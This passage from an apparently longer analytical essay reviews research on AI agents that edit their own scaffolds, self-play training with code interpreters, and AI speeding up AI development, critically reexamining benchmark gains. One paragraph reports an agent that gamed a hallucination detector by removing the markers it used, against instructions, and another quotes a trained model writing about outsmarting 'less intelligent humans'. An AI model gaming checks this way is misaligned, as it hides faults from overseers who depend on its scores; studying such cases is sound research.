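2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests that graded it.
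3. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. The child attempts 10 repair tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140.
6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

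The draw in step 1 favors agents that score well and have few working children. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.1. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system picks it about half as often as the first. This let the search return to agents that looked unpromising. Twice in the line leading to the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent.

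The loop can't change the rules for the archive or replace o1, which does the diagnosis in every round, however good the agents become.

### What the controls show

The repair tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The best agent solved 50.0% of the subset, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of smaller programming exercises in six languages, where OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises. They compared the full system with three restricted versions (in percent):

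| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later version.

The third row matters most for the self-improvement argument. In that version, the agents still changed, but the original agent made every edit, so no improvement could help make the next one. That version still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore needed only the original agent making edits and a search guided by test results.

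The other 11 points are harder to interpret because the full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the controls cost about $10,000 each. Each SWE-bench score also comes from a single run. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because the system picks its winner on the same tasks used to score it. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the winner scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the selection tasks, and its gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The SWE-bench result has no similar check against the full benchmark, and all 200 of its tasks come from three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

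### What the edits changed

The paper prints the successive edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent. They fall into three groups:

| Kind of change | What the edit did |
|---|---|
| New tool | Let the editor show a chosen range of lines |
| New tool | Let the editor replace one exact passage in a file |
| Better procedure | Summarized older messages when the context became too long |
| Better procedure | Produced up to three solutions, ran tests on each and picked the best |
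| Better procedure | Showed earlier attempts and their test results to the next attempt |
| Partly fitted to the benchmark | Rejected solutions that changed nothing or changed only test files |

The new tools hardly extended what the agent could reach. The first agent could already view part of a file through the shell, and the shell's description included the command for printing lines 10 to 25. The new editor made this easier and mistakes less likely.

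Producing several solutions and testing them resembles the selection among Codex's attempts described at the start. It takes more computation per task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the first one. One could measure how much of the 30 points came from extra attempts by giving the first agent three attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

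The last edit in the table suits SWE-bench, where every task requires a change to the program itself, but it would be a nuisance to a user who asked the agent to write more tests.

Fitting to the benchmark can't explain the whole gain, because the agent developed on SWE-bench also did well with other models and on another benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the initial scaffold. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The evolved scaffold also raised the score on Polyglot, which played no part in its development, from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the scaffold developed on Polyglot did.

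The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. It raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. On Polyglot, it took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three exercises out of 225 for each model. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the small gains suggest that most of the edits fixed problems that o3-mini had with the first scaffold and the Claude models didn't.

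The loop also improves whatever the test measures, even if that isn't what people wanted. In another experiment, the goal was to stop the model from inventing tool calls and results. The scoring program detected these by looking for markers that the scaffold added to real calls. One agent got a perfect score after two edits by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It still invented tool results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

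### Better ways to choose an edit

Later systems keep the archive but are designed to waste fewer rounds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks parents by how well their descendants have performed, because an agent with a mediocre score may still lead to good ones.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that method but gives the agent more evidence for each edit. Instead of a single failure, the agent may see its own attempts at two tasks, or another agent's attempt at the task it failed. Comparing attempts can narrow down the cause. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on ten features of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. A guess based on that failure alone has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three of those features, the chance rises to one in three.

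Both methods started from the same scaffold, used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had 200 test runs and 24 edits. The last two rows show the scores, in percent, of agents developed on Polyglot and then tested on other benchmarks without further editing.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
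| SWE-bench Pro, subset | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, subset | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The newer method led every time, but its lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks. On Polyglot it is about nine.

In tests that removed part of the method, agents that could compare only their own attempts scored 74.6% on Polyglot, and agents that could compare only with another agent scored 79.7%. Both scores are close to the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither comparison. Surprisingly, agents that could make both comparisons scored 93.2%. Each comparison may need the other, or scores may vary widely from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of runs.

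The rewritten scaffold also helped other models. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%, three times Qwen's gain. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the paper treats as a stronger model, had started 23 points below Qwen. The starting scaffold evidently suited it badly, and much of its gain may have come from fixing that.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict which edits would help before testing them. Each run first tests 96 practice edits, then fits a simple formula that predicts an edit's score from the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the edit's text. For each of the next 24 steps, the model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

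The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The study is still valuable because it repeated every condition 12 times, gave each method the same number of test runs, and scored the winners on tasks that were not used to choose them. HumanEval+ extends the set of problems that OpenAI used to test Codex.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
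|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best practice edit | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Predicting scores first | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

Predicting scores had at most a small advantage over Huxley-Gödel selection. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the difference was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). The improvement over the starting scaffold was more consistent, at 4 to 8 points, though far below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30. The tasks and starting scaffolds differ too much for a direct comparison, but the smaller gains aren't inflated by choosing the best scaffold on the same tasks used to measure its improvement.

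### When the edits mostly repair bad habits

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what such edits contain. The same improvement loop ran with three models on bugs in eight programming languages. It could edit the prompt, a short list of lessons, a set of tools, and small programs called hooks that run at particular moments. It had three rounds and 20 practice tasks per language. The table shows the percentage of separate test tasks solved before and after the loop, for five of the languages.

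| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 / 87.1 | 34.3 / 65.7 | 22.9 / 27.1 |
| Java | 2.9 / 82.9 | 24.3 / 54.3 | 22.9 / 28.6 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 / 86.5 | 44.2 / 63.5 | 46.2 / 44.2 |
| Go | 13.0 / 37.0 | 18.5 / 33.3 | 22.2 / 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 / 73.2 | 73.2 / 66.1 | 67.9 / 67.9 |

Claude Haiku's C++ score rose from 12.9% to 87.1% mainly because the agent stopped editing test files, not because it became much better at programming. The grader adds its own tests to the agent's changes. If the agent has edited the same test files, the changes conflict, no tests run, and the agent gets no credit. This caused 16 of the 18 failures in the first C++ round. According to the model that diagnosed them, the repairs themselves matched the reference solutions. After the loop added an instruction never to modify test files, most of these failures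 stopped.

The same pattern appeared throughout the study. Of the 256 tasks that the agents solved more often after the edits, the original agent had changed a test file in 81% and broken the build in another 7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the edits help a model do what it already can, and acknowledge that the size of the gains depends partly on the grader. Outside such a benchmark, adding a test alongside a repair is often good practice.

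The loop almost never wrote a new tool. To see whether tools would have helped, Yang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku a program for finding duplicated code, on C++ tasks where they thought it might be useful. Without the program, the loop raised the score from 11.1% to 22.2%. With the program installed from the start, the score fell from 11.1% to 9.3%. According to the paper, the tool took up steps and attention that would otherwise have gone into better working habits.

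This result comes from one tool, one model and one language, and probably from few attempts. The three percentages are consistent with 6, 12 and 5 successes out of 54, and if those are the counts, chance could explain much of the difference. Also, a program for finding duplicates doesn't address the failures that mattered most in the rest of the study.

The instructions to the editing model may also explain why it wrote so few tools. It received a table matching common failures to the part of the scaffold most likely to need changing, and no row listed the tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, prompted o1 to name a feature or tool to add or improve, and its agents did change their tools. The number of tools an agent writes may therefore depend on the instructions it is given.

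### What makes a stored library useful

An agent that saves its tools and lessons builds up a library for later tasks. Yang and colleagues moved lessons and tools between languages, which shows how much a library's value depends on what it contains. They measured how much of the usual gain a borrowed library preserved:

retention = (u − m) / (n − m)

Here m is the score with the starting scaffold, n is the score with the scaffold developed for that language, and u is the score with the borrowed one.

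For the first test, a model condensed the lessons from all the languages into ten general rules, such as making the smallest possible change and running the failing test before submitting. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these rules did about as well on Go and JavaScript as the specialized scaffolds. They preserved 68% of the gain for Java, 65% for C++ and 48% for TypeScript. Much of the rest probably came from details the general rules left out, such as each language's build commands.

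In the second test, the complete scaffold for each of five languages was used on the other four. This helped in 18 of the 20 combinations and preserved 63% of the gain on average. But the JavaScript scaffold lowered the TypeScript score from 44% to about zero, a retention of −230%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score to a missing rule. TypeScript code can pass its tests and still contain type errors that the grader rejects, and the borrowed JavaScript scaffold had no rule to check for them. But the starting scaffold, which scored 44%, also lacked that rule. Its absence can explain why the score didn't rise, but something in the borrowed scaffold must have made the agent worse.

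A library therefore helps when it holds knowledge that the task requires and the model wouldn't otherwise apply. The loop was poor at finding such knowledge beyond general good practice. In one experiment, the researchers changed the environment so that the tests would run only after the agent took a particular step, which the error message named. The loop wrote its usual advice about testing but never saved this requirement, and the score fell from 76.1% to 71.7%.

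### Does one improvement make the next one easier?

A system's score can rise even if the system isn't getting better at improving itself. A child inherits its parent's code, so a good parent will tend to have good children even if its edits are no better than other agents' edits. A direct test would have an early agent and a late agent improve the same code.

In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent made every edit. That version reached 39.0% and its progress leveled off early, while the full version, in which improved agents did the editing, reached 50.0%. Improved agents also broke their code less often. In the full version, 51.3% of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of 80 when the first agent did the editing.

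These results suggest some compounding, since a system that produces fewer broken agents gets more out of each round. But the full run also cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor. It cost about $540 per working agent, compared with about $385, partly because better agents went on to longer tests. Running the fixed-editor version with the same $22,000 budget would show whether the improved editors were worth the money.

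Yang and colleagues tested the editor more directly by changing the model that wrote the edits while DeepSeek-V4-Flash still solved the tasks. On Go, the score rose from 18.5% to 35.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor, 34.2% with the much weaker GPT-OSS-20B, and 33.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself.

A much stronger editor made almost no difference. If this were true in general, improving the editor would do little for the next round, and the improvements couldn't compound. But the experiment covers only one language and one task-solving model. Any of the three editors could notice that the agent should leave the test files alone, and a stronger editor might matter more after the loop has fixed such obvious problems.

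In the available results, improvement slows quickly. Claude Haiku's score on the C++ practice tasks rose from 10.0% to 62.5% in the first round and to 72.5% in the second, and the third round added nothing. In the experiments of Darzi and colleagues, the practice edits were at most two steps from the starting scaffold, but the best of them achieved between 28% and 65% of the final gain. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a run longer than 80 rounds would keep improving.

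Frozen weights are a likely reason for the flattening. In 38.7% of the failures that Yang and colleagues diagnosed, the agent's repair was wrong even though its changes didn't conflict with the tests or break the build. GPT-5-mini rarely made the mistakes that the loop was good at fixing. Its remaining failures came from not finding the faulty code or not repairing it correctly, and none of the loop's instructions helped much with those. Zhang and colleagues propose letting an agent also rewrite its own training program, so that it could change the weights.

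## Models that train on problems checked by running code

The agents in the previous section changed their software but not their weights. Running code can also help change the weights. A model that writes programs can run them to find out what they return, which lets it set itself problems with known answers and train on them. If the improved model then writes better problems, each round of training could help the next.

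In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in which people supply no training problems. A single model acts as both a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them.

### One round of Absolute Zero

Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output.

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input for it.
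2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system discards the problem if the program fails, returns nothing or uses a package from a list of risky ones.
3. The interpreter runs the program again. If the two outputs differ, the program involves chance and the problem has no single answer, so the system discards it too.
4. The system hides one part of the problem, and the solver tries to work it out in writing.
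5. The interpreter checks the solver's answer.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, with a reward for each role.

Suppose the program adds the digits of a number and the input is 4,907, so the interpreter returns 20. With the output hidden, the solver has to predict 20. With the input hidden, it has to find a number that gives 20. It might answer 992, which the interpreter would accept because 9 + 9 + 2 = 20. With the program hidden, the solver has to write one from a description and a few examples, and the interpreter also tests it on examples the solver wasn't given.

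Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one program, which returned its input unchanged. The model wrote all the later problems itself.

### How hard should a problem be?

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If s is the share of successful attempts, then

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A problem the solver gets right 10% of the time earns a reward of 0.9, one it gets right 50% of the time earns 0.5, and one it always gets right earns 0. A problem it never gets right also earns 0, because the solver has no successful attempt to learn from.

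This reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares good attempts with bad ones, and the attempts differ most when half of them succeed. If s is the success rate, the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which deals with longer tasks, instead uses 1 − |2s − 1|, which is 0.2 at 10%, 1 at 50% and 0 at 100%.

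Zhao and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8% on average over code and mathematics when they trained both the proposer and the solver. When they trained only the solver, it reached 45.4%, so training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7 points.

### What the training added to the weights

The table shows average scores before and after training, in percent.

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics |
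|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 / 55.2 | 27.5 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 / 54.9 | 18.8 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 / 61.6 | 23.9 / 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 / 63.6 | 20.2 / 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 / 31.6 | 3.4 / 6.8 |

The solver reasons in text and never calls the interpreter, so these gains come entirely from changes to its weights. The Qwen models gained most in mathematics, although every training problem was about a program.

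The gains in mathematics may be smaller than they look. Before Absolute Zero training, the 14B model scored lower than the 7B model in mathematics, although it scored higher on code. The larger model probably didn't know less mathematics, so part of its low score probably came from how it wrote its answers. Also, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B released by its developers scores 56.3% on code and 37.0% on mathematics, about the same as the version trained with Absolute Zero.

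Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero had the best overall score among comparable 7B models, 50.4% against 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But Absolute Zero reached that score starting from the coding version of Qwen, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored 46.8%, slightly worse than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that started from the coding version, Absolute Zero clearly beat the three trained on curated problems, which scored between 41.5% and 44.3%.

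These results show that a model can improve by training on problems that it wrote and an interpreter checked. They don't show how much the interpreter contributed, because the experiments don't include a model trained on the same problems with unchecked answers.

### Self-play with the interpreter available

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model. One writes competition-style mathematics problems, and the other solves them and can run Python while it works. The writer earns reward when the solver's answers to a problem disagree with one another and for each time the solver calls the interpreter, up to four calls per problem. It loses reward for repeating itself.

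The interpreter here does calculations during an attempt but, unlike in Absolute Zero, doesn't determine the correct answer. The system treats the most common answer from ten attempts as correct.

Xia and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. R-Zero in the table is another self-play method, but it uses no tools. The scores are average percentages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | 4B | 8B |
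|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Base model with interpreter | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero, no interpreter | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0, with interpreter | 52.5 | 58.2 |

The paper's main result is an 18% relative improvement for the 8B model, from 49.2% to 58.2%. Of those 9 points, 4 came from giving the untrained model the interpreter. Training added the other 5, a relative improvement of about 9% over the untrained model with the interpreter.

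Agent0 beats R-Zero by about 3.5 points at both 4B and 8B, but only Agent0 had the interpreter during the test. Giving the interpreter to the untrained 8B model raised its score by more than that lead. For the untrained 4B model, the increase was about half the lead. Testing Agent0 with the interpreter switched off would show how much of its gain remains without the tool, but Xia and colleagues don't report this test. Their results therefore show that the model and interpreter together perform better after training, but leave open whether the model has learned to do better without the interpreter.

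They did test training without the reward for tool use, and the 8B model's mathematics score fell from 58.2% to 48.7%. It fell to 47.9% without the penalty for repetition, and to 46.8% when the problem writer received no training. All three scores are below the 49.2% of the untrained model without an interpreter. If the tests were otherwise the same, the model did worse after training on poorly chosen problems than with no training.

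### Practicing with tools that don't exist

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to tool calls in general, such as calls that book a flight or a hotel. A generator writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. A solver gets the request and the list, and has to write the same call.

The tools exist only as descriptions, so the system computes rewards by comparing text instead of running the tools. Software can check that a call names a listed tool, fills in the required inputs and takes its values from the request, but not whether the call is a sensible response. To judge that, the system has the solver rate the match between request and call from 1 to 5, and keeps only tasks on which the solver's own answers agree well with the generator's.

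The table gives the published averages over five tests of tool calling, in percent.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 44.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.1 | 40.5 |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 92.5% for the 1.5B model, whose score rose from 24.85% to 47.84%. The trained model still gets more than half of the calls wrong, and the relative improvement is so large partly because the model started so low. The 3B Qwen model started much higher, gained about 10%, and ended less than a point above the smaller one.

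Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on four curated datasets with 4,000 to 210,000 examples. These versions averaged between 43.6% and 46.1%. They conclude from this that "the model itself knows best what data it needs." The lead is too small to support such a broad conclusion. The five scores behind the published 47.84% average 47.3%, only 1.2 points above the best curated dataset, and that dataset led on one of the tests, API-Bank, by 62.0% to 50.6%.

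With a frozen generator, the 1.5B model still reached 41.7%, about 73% of the gain it made when the generator improved alongside the solver. Using the same weights as both generator and solver reached only 30.4%, although Absolute Zero also trains one model in both roles, and that model does improve.

### Tasks that take many steps

Long tasks make self-play harder because possible tasks are hard to identify in advance and the solver may almost never finish. Explorer-Zero addresses both problems in simulated environments. A proposer explores, chooses a task and carries it out, and the system saves the final state of the environment. The solver then starts from the same point and succeeds if it reaches a matching state. The task must be possible because the proposer has already reached that state.

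The proposer can also mark subtasks along the way. In one task, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, marked that step as a subtask, and put the plate back. A solver that cools the plate but doesn't return it gets partial credit.

Partial credit matters because of how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The method compares a group of attempts at the same task, and learns nothing from the rewards if they are all equal. With a success rate of 1% and 16 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is

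0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

The system would need 299 attempts per task to bring this below 5%. But 16 can be enough if failed attempts complete different numbers of subtasks. One weakness is that an attempt that completes every subtask but fails the task gets the same reward as a success.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AppWorld (everyday apps that the model controls by writing code). They used models with 4 billion weights for the first two and 30 billion for AppWorld. The table below gives the percentage of tasks completed. It includes Self-Challenging, a method whose problem writer writes programs to check the solver's results but doesn't learn.

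| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Tasks written by people | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then tasks written by people | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Tasks written by people still gave better results than self-play. Combining the two worked best, although that version also trained for longer. In Tool-R0, self-play followed by training on a curated dataset also beat either one alone.

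Explorer-Zero completed 59.7% of the AppWorld tasks with subtasks and 45.8% without them. Subtasks helped most on the most complex tasks, as one would expect if partial credit helps when complete successes are rare.

### Errors in self-made answers

An interpreter gives the correct output even for a useless program, but a majority vote among a model's answers can be wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts but makes the same mistake in 50%. The vote will usually select the mistake, and training will reward it. Agent0's problem writer gets the highest reward when exactly 50% of the answers agree, so training pushes it toward such problems. Xia and colleagues reduce the effect by giving less weight to problems with low agreement, but this doesn't help when most attempts share the same mistake.

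A vote also can't show whether a problem makes sense. Of the nine examples Xia and colleagues print, one asks for a proof, so it has no final answer to compare. Another divides a circle into 2,023 equal arcs and assumes that two of the division points are directly opposite each other, which is impossible with an odd number of points. The system may have filtered out both before training.

It is less clear how much these errors matter. In Xia and colleagues' mathematics tests, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero at both model sizes, even though R-Zero relies on votes to check answers and Absolute Zero uses an interpreter. But R-Zero probably had the advantage of training on problems more like those in the tests.

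Explorer-Zero allows a closer comparison between two ways of deciding which final state is correct. Liu and colleagues' version of R-Zero, which also explores to find tasks, uses the most common final state among the solver's attempts. The version of Explorer-Zero without subtasks uses the state that the proposer recorded. The two scored almost the same on ScienceWorld (24.8% with votes and 24.7% with recorded states) and on AppWorld (47.3% and 45.8%). On ALFWorld, the version with votes scored only 24.3%, while the one with recorded states scored 65.7%. These ALFWorld scores come from different sets of test tasks, but the full Explorer-Zero method scored about the same on both sets, so the difference in tasks can't explain the gap. Reliable checking therefore made a large difference in one environment and almost none in the other two.

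Reliable checking also doesn't guarantee acceptable reasoning. While designing a program whose output would be hard to work out, the Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." The reward would not discourage such statements, because the interpreter checks the problems and answers but not the reasoning behind them.

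### How long the gains last

Agent0 ran for three rounds. Its mathematics scores changed as follows, starting from the base model with the interpreter:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.2 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

The smaller model made almost all its progress in the first round, while the larger one improved steadily. Acikgoz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they extended Tool-R0 to five rounds. The smaller models peaked around the third round and then leveled off or got slightly worse, but the 3B model was still improving after the fifth. Absolute Zero's 3B model leveled off on tasks like its training problems, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving beyond 200 training steps.

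Larger models may take longer to reach their limit. None of these results is evidence that the gains grow from round to round, as they would if each improvement made the next one easier. The 8B model's gains of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.7 points are roughly constant.

In Explorer-Zero's tests on AppWorld, the solver improved at first when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring beforehand, but it later lost much of that gain. A version that explored but had no subtasks made little progress after its first 60 steps. The full method was still improving when training stopped after four rounds.

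Loss of variety is one likely cause of such limits. Explorer-Zero's proposer gradually went from using an average of 5.9 functions per task to 5.2, and the share of its tasks involving more than one app fell from 27% to 18%. Without the reward for subtasks, its exploration narrowed faster. Absolute Zero counters repetition by showing the proposer earlier problems and asking for something different. When Zhao and colleagues left out the earlier problems, the mathematics score fell from 38.4% to 33.1%.

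### Do the models solve anything new?

All four papers base their main results on one attempt per problem or on the average of several. None compares how many problems the trained model and its base model each solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Self-play might therefore have the same limit Yue and colleagues found for other text-only reinforcement learning, which made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but didn't extend the range of problems they could solve. Xia and colleagues made 32 attempts at each AIME problem, so their data would allow this comparison for up to 32 attempts per problem.

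The rewards for choosing problems make such a limit plausible. Tool-R0 gives the generator no difficulty reward for a task that the solver fails in all eight attempts. A solver that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99.2% of the time. Each round therefore favors tasks that the current solver can already solve sometimes. The range of tasks it can solve could still grow over several rounds, if practice on these tasks enables it to solve harder ones.

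Explorer-Zero depends less on complete successes. Its proposer can do something first and describe it as a task afterward, which is easier than reaching a goal someone else has set. The solver can then learn from partial credit on a task it has never finished. This is a promising way to extend what a model can do, but showing that it does would require a comparison over many attempts.

### Where the data comes from

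Absolute Zero supports both sides of the dispute. The model improved because it trained on new examples, as the data view holds, and running code produced the answers in those examples and graded the solver's work, as the tool view holds. The two views are compatible here because the tool is the source of the data. Morris's list of data sources already covers this case, since it includes verifiers.

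The interpreter supplies only computation here, so the solver can learn to work out the answers without it.

Defenders of the data view can reply that "zero data" means only that people supplied no training problems. Absolute Zero starts from a pretrained model, which learned Python and English from text written mostly by people. Its gains also depended on the starting model, averaging 13.2 points for the 14B coding model and 3.2 for Llama. Before Absolute Zero training, the coding version of the 7B model scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics than the general version, and afterward it scored slightly higher.

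The other systems also depend on human knowledge. Agent0 prompts a model to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to avoid famous contest problems. A model can follow such instructions only if it has learned about students and contests. In Tool-R0, people choose the subject areas and the mix of tasks. Explorer-Zero needs simulated homes and apps that people built.

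This reply explains why self-play can start, but not why the model improves. Self-play added no new human text. To credit human text with the gain, a defender of the data view has to claim that the ability was already in the weights and that self-play only brought it out. A test with many attempts would examine that claim. Human examples also aren't always necessary. Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

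But Go has rules that decide who won, and self-play for language models needs a similar way to check results. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time. Explorer-Zero needs an environment that software can reset and compare with a saved state. A historical argument or a piece of legal advice has no such check. Agent0's votes work for any question with a short answer, but they don't guarantee that the answer is right.

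Training on checkable problems may still help with other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, the 8B model scored 54.8% with the interpreter before Agent0's training and 63.4% after, although the training covered only mathematics. But those questions also have an answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement extends to work that software can't grade.

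## Whether tool-using models speed up the building of better models

AI companies now use models with code execution to help build the next models. A model that works as an engineer or researcher can affect everything that goes into its successor, from low-level code to the training method. By contrast, an agent that edits its own scaffold does not change its weights, and self-play only adds new problems to train on.

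### A small loop that closed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of candidate programs for the same problem. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions, and the search continues from the programs that score well.

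*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data center scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's improvements to this operation cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

So a model with a tool did make its successors cheaper to train, though only slightly. Repeating the process may not add up to much, because there is a limit to how fast this kind of code can get. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a routine running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

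### The same task with newer models

*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

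Anthropic calls the comparison "like-for-like" but doesn't list the tools, time limits or number of attempts. Opus 4 must have been able to run and time code, since the test requires it. If the rest of the setup was also the same, the rise from 3 to 52 came from the newer model. If Mythos Preview could work for longer or run more trials, part of the rise came from the setup.

Access to an interpreter wasn't enough, because Opus 4 had it too. The interpreter was probably necessary for most of the gain, since a model that can't time its code has to guess which changes help. But Anthropic doesn't report a run without code execution, and a strong model might get a good part of the speedup from one well-written program.

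The figure of 52 also depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, tested models on code with less room for improvement. The Decoder reports that METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that a 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. Six AI models started from the optimized code of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speedup of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

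Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, where the lowest fruit is easiest to reach. This would explain both results. A large speedup on unoptimized code is weak evidence of how much the same model can add once experts have spent months on the code.

Anthropic's records of its own programming also suggest that running code matters. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. But Anthropic released Claude Code, the product that lets Claude run code, together with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the increase could have come from the tool, the better model, or both.

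### What the developers measure

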